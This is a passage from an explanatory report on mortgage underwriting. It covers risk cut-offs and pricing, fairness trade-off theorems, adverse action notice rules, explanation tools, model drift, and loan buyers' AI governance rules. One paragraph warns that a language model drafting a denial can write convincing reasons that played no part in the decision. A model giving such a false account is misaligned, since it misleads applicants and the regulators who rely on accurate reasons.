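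The guarantee shifts the loss to the agency, which pays $28,000 for each default. That averages $5,600 per loan in the 20% band, so the lender and the agency together still lose $4,800 per loan. If the agency charged all 2,000 borrowers the same premium, it would need $2,324 from each, though a borrower in the 2% band adds only $560 to its costs. Even with better risk estimates, someone would still have to decide whether safer borrowers, riskier borrowers or taxpayers should pay for the defaults.

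The calculation also leaves out the borrower. Suppose a regulator valued a repaid loan at $10,000 to the family and put the harm of a default at $50,000. Adding these to the lender's figures without the guarantee would raise the break-even risk to 13.5%. If the regulator instead put the harm at $200,000, the break-even risk would fall to 5.5%. Concern for borrowers can therefore support either a looser or a stricter cut-off.

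A lender that sells its loans may lose very little when a borrower defaults. Its main exposure is that Fannie Mae can make it buy back a loan that breaches the representations and warranties, the promises the lender made about the loan when selling it. Fannie Mae widened lenders' relief from these claims in November 2025, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). MBA Newslink's *Advocacy Update* welcomed the relief for certain undisclosed debts for reducing "buyback anxiety". If the hypothetical lender expected to bear the loss on only one default in ten, its break-even risk would be 50%. Its own losses would hardly limit its lending, and the buyer's cut-off would decide who got a loan.

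### Turning risk into a price

Instead of refusing the 20% band, the lender could charge it more. To break even, it needs a gain on each repaid loan of:

p × $40,000 ÷ (1 − p)

That is $816 in the 2% band and $10,000 in the 20% band. If the lender approved everyone at a single price, it would need $3,621 from each borrower who repaid.

Under separate prices, the average charge would be $2,653 in group A and $5,408 in group B, because more of B's applicants are in the riskier band. A single price would remove that gap by charging the 1,300 safer borrowers, many of them in group B, about $2,800 more than is needed to cover their own risk. Both price lists use the same accurate estimates and cover the same losses.

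Competition makes the single price hard to keep. A rival could offer the safer borrowers a loan for $2,000, leaving the first lender with the 20% band and a price that no longer covers its losses. Separate prices give riskier borrowers higher payments, which are harder to make. If charging $10,000 raised the band's risk from 20% to 25%, the lender would need to charge $13,333, which might raise the risk again. Beyond some point, refusing the loan is kinder to the borrower than charging enough to cover the risk.

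Because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy most conventional mortgages, they can spread costs across borrowers more easily than a single lender can. Their fees reflect other aims as well as risk. Fannie Mae (2026) waives fees on some loans to first-time buyers, on its HomeReady loans for people with lower incomes, and on loans under Duty to Serve, a federal program for neglected parts of the market. Eligibility depends on the borrower's income relative to the area median, so a borrower just below the limit can pay less than one just above it who is equally likely to repay.

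### Why accurate scores refuse more of one group's repayers

The hypothetical lender approves 83% of the people in group A who would repay and 55% of those in group B, although its estimates are correct for both groups. The gap arises because the lender refuses everyone in the 20% band, most of whom would repay, and group B has more applicants in that band. Of the 500 applicants from group B in the band, 400 would have repaid, compared with 160 people refused in group A who would have repaid.

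The best-known dispute over this pattern concerned COMPAS, a score used in criminal courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, and that the disparity ProPublica found follows from the equal reliability Northpointe defended.

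In lending terms, Chouldechova compared two conditions. *Predictive parity* means that the refused applicants in each group would default at the same rate. *Error rate balance* means that the groups have the same false positive rate (the share of repayers refused) and the same false negative rate (the share of defaulters approved). An equation connects them:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

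FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share of the whole group that would default, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default (p) | 5.6% | 11% |
| Refused applicants who would default (PPV) | 20% | 20% |
| Defaulters approved (FNR) | 28.6% | 9.1% |
| Repayers refused (FPR) | 16.9% | 44.9% |

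If PPV is the same in both groups but p differs, the groups cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. The exception is a PPV of 100%, where the lender refuses nobody who would have repaid. Among the 6,150 Florida defendants in Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any cut-off with predictive parity would have left the two groups with different FPRs, different FNRs or both.

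Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They set three conditions, which for lending are:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a fraction v of the people given a risk of v default.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who would repay have the same average estimated risk in both groups.
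- **Balance for the positive class:** people who would default have the same average estimated risk in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups default at the same rate or the available data allow perfect prediction. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average estimated risk of repayers and y that of defaulters. If the scores are calibrated, the average estimate across a group equals its default rate p, so:

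p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which means x × (1 − p) = p × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. In the running example, the average estimate for repayers is 5.1% in A and 10.1% in B, and for defaulters it is 14.9% in A and 18.4% in B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a set of scores comes close to meeting all three conditions, the groups' default rates must be close to equal or prediction must be close to perfect. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the model with a human underwriter would not help.

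Neither result determines the size of the gap. The cash-flow variable described earlier, for example, narrowed the gap and left the estimates correct for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up, but they gave a practical reason for keeping calibration. If a score of 10% meant a higher risk in one group than in the other, whoever used the score would have an incentive to treat the groups differently.

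To close the gap while keeping its scores calibrated, the lender would have to change its decisions. It could hold a lottery for group B's applicants in the 20% band and approve 311 of the 500. About 83% of group B's repayers would then get loans, as in group A, but the lottery would be disparate treatment. At the original prices and without a guarantee, it would also reduce the lender's expected profit of $4.06 million by about $1.5 million and add about 62 defaults, all in group B.

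### Lee and Floridi's comparison of trade-offs

Since no model can meet every fairness condition, Lee and Floridi propose comparing the available models by what each would achieve. A lender can learn little about the consequences for borrowers from knowing that one model is 30 percentage points worse on one fairness measure and 15 points better on another. Lee and Floridi compare five algorithms (logistic regression, nearest neighbors, a decision tree, naive Bayes and a random forest) using their 2011 HMDA sample, which covers only Black and non-Hispanic white applicants.

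They imagine a lender with $1 billion that ranks applicants by predicted chance of repayment and lends until the money runs out. They calculate two measures for each algorithm. "Financial inclusion" is the amount lent multiplied by the algorithm's accuracy, so an algorithm with 60% accuracy scores $600 million. "Negative impact on minorities" is the share of Black applicants the algorithm refuses.

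More accurate algorithms generally refused more Black applicants. Naive Bayes was an exception. It was less accurate than the random forest, and switching to the random forest lowered the refusal rate for Black applicants by 10.7 percentage points and raised expected value by $55 million, equivalent to 368 loans of the median size, $150,000. Choosing between logistic regression and the decision tree was harder because the tree added $15.6 million, equivalent to about 103 loans, but raised the refusal rate for Black applicants by 3.8 percentage points.

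A lender can drop naive Bayes without making a value judgment, but choosing the tree means deciding that the extra loans are worth the extra refusals. Adding race as an input made much less difference than changing the algorithm.

The numbers deserve little weight because Lee and Floridi assume that every approved borrower repaid and every refused applicant would have defaulted. An algorithm that approved creditworthy Black applicants whom lenders had refused out of prejudice would therefore score lower on financial inclusion. Lenders in the sample approved 29% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, so an algorithm could score as more accurate by copying that difference. The assumption may explain part of the apparent conflict between financial inclusion and approving Black applicants.

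Lee and Floridi also use "inclusion" in an unusual sense. Every algorithm lends the same $1 billion, and a higher inclusion score means only that the lender expects to get more of it back. Their other measure counts every refusal of a Black applicant as a harm, even if the applicant could not have repaid, as they acknowledge. They present the exercise as a demonstration of a method and draw no conclusions about discrimination in the market. A lender with repayment records could apply the same method to real defaults and losses.

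### The case for separating prediction from decision

Some economists think fairness concerns should affect only how a lender uses its predictions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator, though it may justify different cut-offs for different groups. In their example from college admissions, including race as an input could improve both equity and efficiency.

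Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, developed the argument formally. They imagine a planner who can admit a limited number of people and wants to maximize:

the sum, over everyone admitted, of group weight × expected outcome

For loans, the expected outcome is the chance of repayment. A planner who cares more about access for a disadvantaged group gives its members a higher weight. Rambachan and colleagues proved that the best policy ranks people by the most accurate prediction available and then applies a separate cut-off to each group. The weights affect the cut-offs but not the prediction, which the researchers call "equity irrelevance".

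Suppose the hypothetical lender has money for only 1,000 loans. With equal weights, any 1,000 of the 1,300 safe applicants, those in the 2% band, are an equally good choice. With a weight of 1.1 for group B, its 500 safe applicants each count for 1.1 × 0.98 = 1.08 and get loans first. The other 500 loans go to safe applicants in group A, who each count for 0.98. With a weight of 1.25, even group B's applicants in the 20% band count for 1.25 × 0.80 = 1.00, slightly more than a safe applicant in group A, so all 1,000 loans go to group B. The risk estimates are the same in all three cases, and the repayment data can't determine which weight is right.

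The planner would also keep using biased data. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of an employer whose old performance reviews were unfair to one group. As long as the reviews carry some information about productivity, the employer does better to use them and correct for the bias than to discard them. Correcting for the bias requires a reasonable idea of its size, which a mortgage lender may not have if it has never lent to certain applicants.

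Rambachan and colleagues then consider a regulator overseeing private firms, some of which want to discriminate. When people make decisions, the regulator can't tell whether a firm uses a variable because it predicts the outcome or because it screens out a group. If firms use algorithms and disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the regulator can check. In their model, the regulator should then allow any predictive variable, and discrimination disappears. For this conclusion, they also assume that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome regardless of group.

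American law rules out most of this program, since a lender can't use race as an input or apply a different cut-off to each racial group. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) questions the assumption that every use of race to remove bias from a model is itself discrimination that must be defended as affirmative action, though its argument is weakest for separate cut-offs.

These legal limits weaken the case against fairness work on the model. The theorem assumes the planner can adjust the cut-off for each group. A lender that must apply one cut-off to everyone can reduce a disparity only by moving that cut-off or changing the model, so a preference for fairness may reasonably affect which model it picks. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (2025) goes further and argues that developers should build the economic setting into the learning algorithm, because higher accuracy alone won't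 improve social outcomes.

Lenders still have a good practical reason to keep the estimates accurate. Suppose a fairness penalty led a model to report a risk of 15% for group B's 500 riskier applicants when the true risk was 20%. If the lender approved them all, it would expect 75 defaults and get 100, an unplanned loss of $1 million. Anyone who later used the same estimates to set prices or reserves would repeat the mistake. If the lender wants to make those loans anyway, it should record the true risk and raise its cut-off, so that everyone can see the losses it has chosen to accept.

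### Whether accurate prediction justifies a disparity

Lenders often defend a disparity by saying their model accurately predicts default. The strongest version of this argument separates the possible causes of a gap before calling it bias, as *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) recommends. The gap might come from errors in the model or from a badly measured outcome. If the lender has ruled those out, the remaining gap reflects a real difference in repayment. With one cut-off for everyone, the lender refuses only applicants whose expected cost is above that limit, whatever their group. Approving more people from one group would mean making loans the lender expects to lose money on, and some of those borrowers would lose their homes.

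Defenders can also answer the complaint about unequal error rates. Lee and Floridi quote Corbett-Davies and Goel, who argue that such differences reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. The running example supports this argument. The lender refuses more of B's repayers because more of B's applicants are in the 20% band, and it cannot tell which of them would repay.

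This defense rebuts the charge that the lender overstates group B's risk, but it doesn't justify the cut-off. The same accurate estimates supported refusing 700 people when there was no guarantee and approving all of them when there was one.

Calibration is also a weak standard of accuracy. Suppose groups A and B live in separate neighborhoods and the lender's model considers only the neighborhood. The model gives everyone in A a risk of 5.6% and everyone in B a risk of 11%, and both figures are correct on average. With a cut-off of 9.1%, the lender approves all of group A and none of group B, which is redlining even though the score is calibrated. The lender would also earn only $1.5 million, compared with $4.06 million from the two-band model. A lender that defends its model as calibrated therefore has to show that it made reasonable use of the information it could get.

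Better information would help some groups more than others. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) observes that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme risk estimates, which can leave them underrepresented when people are selected by risk. Applicants with thin credit files are a likely example, since few of them get an estimate low enough for approval. In the running example, the lender cannot distinguish the 280 people with a true risk of 5% from the others in the 20% band. Without a guarantee, their loans would earn an average of $1,800 each, so the lender forgoes about $504,000.

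However, more accurate estimates don't always help the group with fewer approvals. With the guarantee, the lender approved everyone under the old model, but the cash-flow model estimates that 420 people have a default risk above the 25% break-even point. Approval rates fall from 100% to 88% for group A and 70% for group B, and the adverse impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.795. Refusing the 420 would prevent 126 defaults but turn away 294 people who would have repaid. Greater accuracy makes this trade-off clearer but doesn't show whether it is worth making.

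Accuracy also depends on what the model predicts. Rambachan and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on which outcome to predict, but note that people often don't. They cite a health-care algorithm that produced large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of treating patients instead of their health. The mortgage equivalent is a model that accurately predicts late payments when the lender's losses come from foreclosures.

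People also disagree about which causes of default a lender should take into account. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021) describes one argument for accuracy, that a model with few errors gives people the loan and interest rate they "deserve". This is hard to accept as a general rule, because repayment depends partly on parents' wealth, disability and discrimination by employers. Separating effort from circumstances doesn't solve the problem either, because people only partly control their income, which no lender could sensibly ignore.

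But a loan can be unaffordable even if the reason is unjust. If discrimination at work has made someone's income unstable, the lender didn't cause the problem, and a large debt could make that person worse off. This is a better argument for sharing the cost, through a public guarantee or help with the down payment, than for expecting one lender to absorb it. Accurate prediction can show that a refusal was a reasonable response to a risk, but whether the applicant should bear that risk alone is a political question.

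### Who makes these choices now

For most conventional mortgages, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set the main cut-off. Fannie Mae predicted in its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* that dropping its 620 minimum score would have a negligible effect on the number of favorable recommendations. The next change got less attention but probably mattered more. Fannie Mae revised Desktop Underwriter's risk assessment and minimum credit risk standards for files created on or after June 27, 2026, and expected a "moderate reduction" in favorable recommendations, according to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update* (2026).

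Fannie Mae attributed the June update to its regular review of market conditions and loan performance, and said such updates keep mortgages safe and sustainable for homeowners and for the company. The notes don't include the old or new limit or identify which applicants would be affected. The same release improved DU's ability to count cash-flow history in a borrower's favor, which should help some people with 12 months of bank data. A borrower refused in July therefore couldn't tell whether the risk estimate or the limit had changed.

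FHFA has a strong influence on prices. Sinnock (2026) reported in *Pulte nears LLPA fee tweaks as GSE margin shifts loom* that FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, was considering changes to selected loan fees in August 2026. HUD sets the terms of FHA insurance, which affect how much a lender loses when an FHA borrower defaults. Companies that buy loans from smaller lenders can add their own limits, though Pennymac accepts standard loans on which no borrower has a credit score if DU approves them. The lender's executives decide the rest, including its overlays, its margin and the cut-off for any loans it keeps.

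### How lenders could record their choices

A lender could document its choice on one page by listing the policies it considered and the expected results of each. The table does this for the hypothetical lender, at the original prices. The guarantor's costs are shown before subtracting any premiums it collects.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected defaults | Lender's profit | Guarantor's cost |
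|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-band model, 9.1% cut-off | 800 | 500 | 26 | $4.06 million | None |
| Approve everyone, no guarantee | 1,000 | 1,000 | 166 | $0.70 million | None |
| Approve everyone, with guarantee | 1,000 | 1,000 | 166 | $5.34 million | $4.65 million |
| Cash-flow model, 9.1% cut-off | 880 | 700 | 40 | $4.56 million | None |
| Cash-flow model with guarantee, 25% cut-off | 880 | 700 | 40 | $5.68 million | $1.12 million |

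Without a guarantee, the cash-flow model with a 9.1% cut-off earns more profit and approves more loans than the two-band model, but it also leads to 14 more defaults. Approving everyone without a guarantee would still earn the lender a small profit, so an executive who rejects that policy can't honestly say that it would bankrupt the company. The executive could say that 420 more loans don't justify $3.9 million in lost profit and 126 more defaults, and a reviewer could then dispute that judgment directly.

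*Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* proposes a similar practice called Key Ethics Indicators. The decision-maker chooses measures that suit the use and checks whether the algorithm's results match the decision-maker's stated values. This improves on a standard fairness test because someone has to write down the values. However, a lender can choose measures that make its existing policy look good, so an outsider should have some say in which ones are used.

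The best time to review a cut-off is after the model is trained but before it is used, because the lender can then calculate approvals and losses at every possible cut-off and hasn't yet refused anyone. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes rules and checks at this stage from those that apply before training or after deployment.

Fannie Mae could publish such a record without revealing DU's formula. For the June change, it could have run a sample of past applications through the old and new standards and reported approvals by race, sex and income, along with the defaults it expected to avoid.

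## Explaining denials and monitoring the model in use

A lender that refuses an application has to send the applicant an adverse action notice, which states its reasons. The notice is often the only explanation the applicant gets. The lender also has to keep checking its model after launch, because applicants, the economy and the habits of its staff change.

### What the notice must contain

ECOA requires a notice for every refusal. The CFPB's Regulation B, in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, normally in writing. The notice must identify the lender and its federal regulator and summarize ECOA's ban on discrimination. It must also give the specific reasons for the refusal or explain that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days.

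The lender must give its principal reasons for a denial, and "did not meet our internal standards" or "score too low" is not specific enough. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the application, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But it must give a principal reason even if the connection with credit looks odd, and the commentary uses the age of the applicant's car as an example.

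A lender's reasons for denying a loan must come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes scoring but an underwriter refuses the loan, the lender must draw its reasons from the factors the underwriter reviewed. If a fixed rule caused the refusal, such as a ban on recent bankruptcies, the lender must name the bankruptcy. A lender that refuses a loan after Desktop Underwriter returns "Refer with Caution" therefore probably can't give that recommendation as its reason.

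When the lender relied even partly on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered that score. The lender must also name the credit bureau, explain that the bureau didn't make the decision, and tell the applicant about the rights to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. Borrowers whose reports led to materially worse terms than many other customers got are generally entitled to a similar notice.

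Disclosing the factors behind an applicant's credit score doesn't satisfy ECOA's requirement to give the specific reasons for a denial. The score might be low because of recent credit inquiries, while the lender denied the loan because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, which credit scores don't include.

### Whether the CFPB's circulars still apply

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a denial even if their algorithm makes that difficult. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons don't accurately describe the reasons for the denial.

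The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB (2025) argued that agencies should impose binding duties on the public through regulations, not guidance.

The duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The July 2026 changes to Regulation B did not change the commentary's wording, which requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The appendix to Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduces, accepts "proper use" of the sample forms as compliance. A lender that ticks the nearest box when the true reason isn't listed would have trouble showing that it used the form properly.

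The withdrawal removed the CFPB's explicit instruction to validate any method that approximates a complex model. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) points out that state examiners, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents, so lenders still have reason to validate their methods.

### Points lost on a scorecard

Under the commentary, a lender can choose reasons from a scorecard by comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with the average for applicants who barely passed or the average for all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

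The scorecard described earlier subtracts about 0.87 points for each percentage point of debt-to-income ratio, 0.43 for each percentage point of loan-to-value ratio, and 26 for a late payment in the past year. The cut-off is 587 points. Suppose an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 54%, a loan-to-value ratio of 90% and a recent late payment scores 578. The averages in this table are invented.

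| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Points lost against them | Average of all applicants | Points lost against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 54% | 46% | 6.9 | 38% | 13.8 |
| Late payment | Yes | 80% had one | 5.2 | 20% had one | 20.8 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90% | 92% | None (gains 0.9) | 80% | 4.3 |

The main reason for the denial is the debt-to-income ratio when the applicant is compared with people who barely passed, and the late payment when the comparison is with all applicants. The loan-to-value ratio isn't a reason in the first comparison and ranks third in the second. Both answers are accurate, and the lender may use either method. It should choose one before launch and apply it to everyone, because staff who chose case by case could pick the more convenient reason.

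The applicant would not learn from either notice what to do next. Either cutting the debt-to-income ratio to 43% or waiting until the late payment was more than a year old would have been enough for approval.

### Shapley values for a complex model

A boosted-tree model has no table of points, so the lender needs another way to divide the predicted risk among the applicant's characteristics. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by adding the characteristics one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the prediction.

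Suppose a model gives a 2% risk to a reference applicant with good savings and no late payments. A late payment alone raises the risk to 4%, low savings alone raise it to 3%, and both together raise it to 12%. The calculation for an applicant with both is:

- Adding the late payment first raises the risk by 2 points, and low savings then add 8.
- Adding low savings first raises the risk by 1 point, and the late payment then adds 9.
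- The averages are 5.5 points for the late payment and 4.5 for low savings, which together make up the full 10-point increase.

If a scorecard scores each factor separately, Shapley values measured against the average of all applicants equal the points lost in the table's last column. With a complex model, the reasons for a denial can differ from a scorecard's because part of the harm from a late payment can be attributed to low savings instead.

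Related variables cause another difference. If the model had two nearly identical measures of savings, each might get about 2.25 points, and both could fall out of the top four reasons even though low savings mattered a lot. Lenders can reduce this problem by adding up the points for related variables before ranking them.

### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the research nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools. They used credit-bureau records of people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They trained two complex models, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, on 652 variables, and two simpler models, including a logistic regression, on 44. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the logistic regression.

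Five companies then used their tools to name the four main drivers of each refusal for 3,000 applicants whose default risk the boosted-tree model put above 10%. The researchers added four open-source tools. Most tools used SHAP, software that estimates Shapley values. The others used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions for people similar to the applicant.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decision, so the researchers used indirect tests. In one, they found other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named drivers. If the drivers explained the refusal, the model should have refused those applicants too. In another, they improved refused applicants' values on the four drivers and counted how many the model would then approve. They also counted how many drivers each pair of tools both named.

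| Test | Model | SHAP, ranked by harm | LIME | Random variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants approved (lower is better) | Complex | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| | Logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Refused applicants approved after improving four drivers | Complex | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| | Logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Drivers two tools share, out of four | Complex | 1.8 | 0.3 | Not tested |
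| | Logistic regression | 2.4 | 1.1 | Not tested |

On complex models, LIME did little better than choosing variables at random. Tools that ranked variables by the absolute size of their SHAP values did worse than tools that ranked them by how much they hurt the applicant. This is unsurprising, because a variable with a large absolute value may have helped the applicant.

Even the good tools shared fewer than half their drivers on complex models. Much of the disagreement was about closely related variables, such as two measures of card balances. When the researchers grouped variables by type, the overlap rose from 1.8 to about 2.3. A lender that groups variables into broad reasons will therefore give more consistent but less detailed notices.

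The companies were less successful at finding changes that would get a refused applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, they suggested an average of eight changes per person, and 80% of applicants would then have been approved. For the neural network, they suggested an average of 137 changes, and only 27% would have been approved. Many of the suggested changes were larger than any in the data. For about 35% of applicants, the suggested changes did not overlap with the factors that drove the refusal, so a notice that accurately explains a refusal may be useless as advice.

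FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) calls for "cautious optimism" about these tools, which seems right for SHAP ranked by harm. But the matching test shows only that the four drivers are good markers of refusal, not that they caused it. Many of the 3,000 applicants were also so far from the cut-off that no four changes would have helped. The study didn't cover mortgages or how variables are turned into the wording of a notice. A mortgage lender could run the matching test on its own refusals before choosing a tool.

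### Drift in applicants and in the economy

Drift is a change, after launch, in the applicants or in how their characteristics relate to default. Lenders often measure changes in applicants with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (share now − share at launch) × ln(share now ÷ share at launch)

The sum covers every risk band. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a serious shift.

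At launch, 65% of the hypothetical lender's applicants are in the 2% band. If that share falls to 55% a year later, the PSI is only 0.04. But the whole change might have happened in group B, with its share in the band falling from 50% to 30%. The adverse impact ratio would then drop from 0.625 to 0.375. The PSI for group B alone is 0.17, so a lender should calculate it for each group. *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, similarly recommends a dashboard for each group and monthly checks for drift.

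A recession can change default rates even if the applicants look the same. Suppose the rate doubles in both bands, to 4% and 40%. The lender would see 52 defaults on its 1,300 loans instead of the 26 it expected, far more than chance would explain. The model would still rank people correctly, and the lender's decisions would still be right at the 9.1% cut-off, but the lender's prices and reserves would be too low. If the lender waited 24 months to count defaults, it would find out late, so it should watch missed payments in the first few months.

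### Overrides by underwriters

An override is a staff decision to approve someone the model would refuse, or refuse someone it would approve. Suppose underwriters approve 20 of the 200 people the model would refuse in group A, but only 10 of the 500 in group B. The override rate is 10% in A and 2% in B, but the adverse impact ratio barely changes, from 0.625 to 0.622. A lender that monitors only total approvals would therefore miss a fivefold difference in how often its staff override the model's refusals.

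The lender should record who made each override, why, and how the loan performed. If underwriters keep approving people for a good reason that isn't in the model, such as large cash reserves, the developers should consider adding it. But the lender shouldn't treat these borrowers as typical of their risk band, because the underwriters chose them for strengths that others in the band may lack.

### When to rebuild the model

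No single number can tell a lender when to rebuild, because the cause of a change matters more than its size.

| What the lender finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| More applicants in the risky band, with default rates as predicted | Keep the model, and check which groups lost approvals |
| Default rates up by a similar factor in every band | Recalibrate the estimates, then review prices and the cut-off |
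| Bands that no longer separate good borrowers from bad | Rebuild |
| Estimates that have become wrong for one group | Look for a data error, then rebuild with better information |
| An input that is disappearing, such as Classic FICO | Rebuild before it goes |
| Unequal override rates between groups | Review the files and retrain or restrict the underwriters |

The lender should set its triggers before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. A rebuild is also a good time to search again for a less discriminatory alternative.

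### Language models that read documents or draft decisions

A language model can read tax returns and bank statements, summarize a file or draft a decision. Apart from any bias, this creates a new problem, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a vendor's update can change the answers even if the lender reduces the randomness.

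Suppose the applicant for the $320,000 loan is self-employed and the lender refuses anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 43%. On one run the language model reads the applicant's monthly income as $8,000, and on another it leaves out an irregular payment and gets $7,200. With monthly debts of $3,200, the ratio is 40% on the first run and 44% on the second. The applicant's approval would depend on which run the lender used, and tests of the underwriting model wouldn't reveal the problem.

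Running the model twice and sending disagreements to an underwriter would catch some of these errors. If each run had an independent 10% chance of error, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But a badly scanned or ambiguous document may cause the same error in both runs, so staff still need to check a sample against the original documents.

Chang's (2026) opinion piece *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model* warns that varying outputs and layers of vendors can leave lenders unable to reconstruct why they denied a loan, or to defend themselves when a buyer demands that they take a loan back. Because rerunning the model later may give a different answer, the lender has to save the document, the instructions, the model version, the output and any human correction at the time. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* describes a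 guide from TRUE, a mortgage technology company, for tracing borrower data through these steps.

A language model that drafts a denial can write convincing reasons that played no part in the decision. Regulation B requires lenders to give the actual reasons, so the model's own explanation isn't enough. A safer design uses the language model only to extract facts, which staff verify. A scorecard then determines the decision, and a fixed rule selects the reasons listed in the notice.

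### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require

The federal bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models, but the two main loan buyers have written their own rules. Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced requirements that took effect on March 3, 2026. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) followed on August 6.

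Fannie Mae requires lenders to have written policies on AI and a named owner who reviews them at least once a year. Lenders must also hold their vendors to equally protective standards. If Fannie Mae asks, lenders must promptly disclose what AI they use, why, and with what safeguards. The rules apply to any AI used in making or servicing the loans, including tools that read documents. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* notes that they cover systems a lender buys as well as those it builds. A lender therefore needs to find out which of its ordinary software contains AI.

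Freddie Mac's rules are more demanding, according to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*. Lenders must:

- monitor their systems continually for declining performance and for bias;
- assess specific kinds of attack on their systems, and arrange internal and external audits against named security standards;
- divide duties among staff, and have senior management approve the AI policies;
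- cover Freddie Mac's losses from their use of AI.

In its letter, Fannie Mae asks for "trustworthy and ethical" AI but doesn't define either word, mention bias, or set a standard of accuracy. Cooley's account of Freddie Mac's rules doesn't include a required measure of bias, so a lender may still have to decide what to measure and how large a gap is acceptable. Even so, a lender that sells to Freddie Mac now has a contractual duty to look for bias, whatever the courts decide about disparate impact under ECOA.

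## What studies of mortgage decisions have found

Mortgage lenders in the United States deny Black applicants about twice as often as white applicants. According to NCLC's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race Ethnicity Sex and National Origin* (2025), which uses HMDA data on loans for all purposes, lenders denied 27.4% of Black applicants, 20.1% of Hispanic applicants and 14.0% of white applicants in 2024. The gap between the Black and white denial rates was 16.4 percentage points in 2004, peaked at 22.8 in 2008 and had fallen to 13.4 by 2024. But the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was higher in 2024 than in 2004, at almost 2.0 compared with 1.8.

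Figures for 2025 are less complete. iEmergent, a company that sells mortgage-market data, reported that denial rates fell slightly. About 40% of applications from white borrowers and more than 50% of those from Black borrowers did not end in a loan, counting withdrawals and incomplete files as well as denials. Bhatia (2026), in *Denial Rates on Government-Insured Mortgages Steady in 2025*, put the denial rate at 22.0% for FHA loans and 16.1% for loans guaranteed by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), but did not break these rates down by race.

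None of these figures accounts for differences in applicants' finances. Most studies of mortgage decisions estimate how much of the gap remains among applicants with similar finances.

### The Markup's analysis and the industry's reply

The best-known study using public data comes from The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) started with more than 17 million HMDA records from 2019. The analysis kept 2.4 million applications for conventional loans to buy a home to live in, where the lender had either made the loan or denied it. A logistic regression controlled for 17 variables, including income, property value, the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, and the type of lender.

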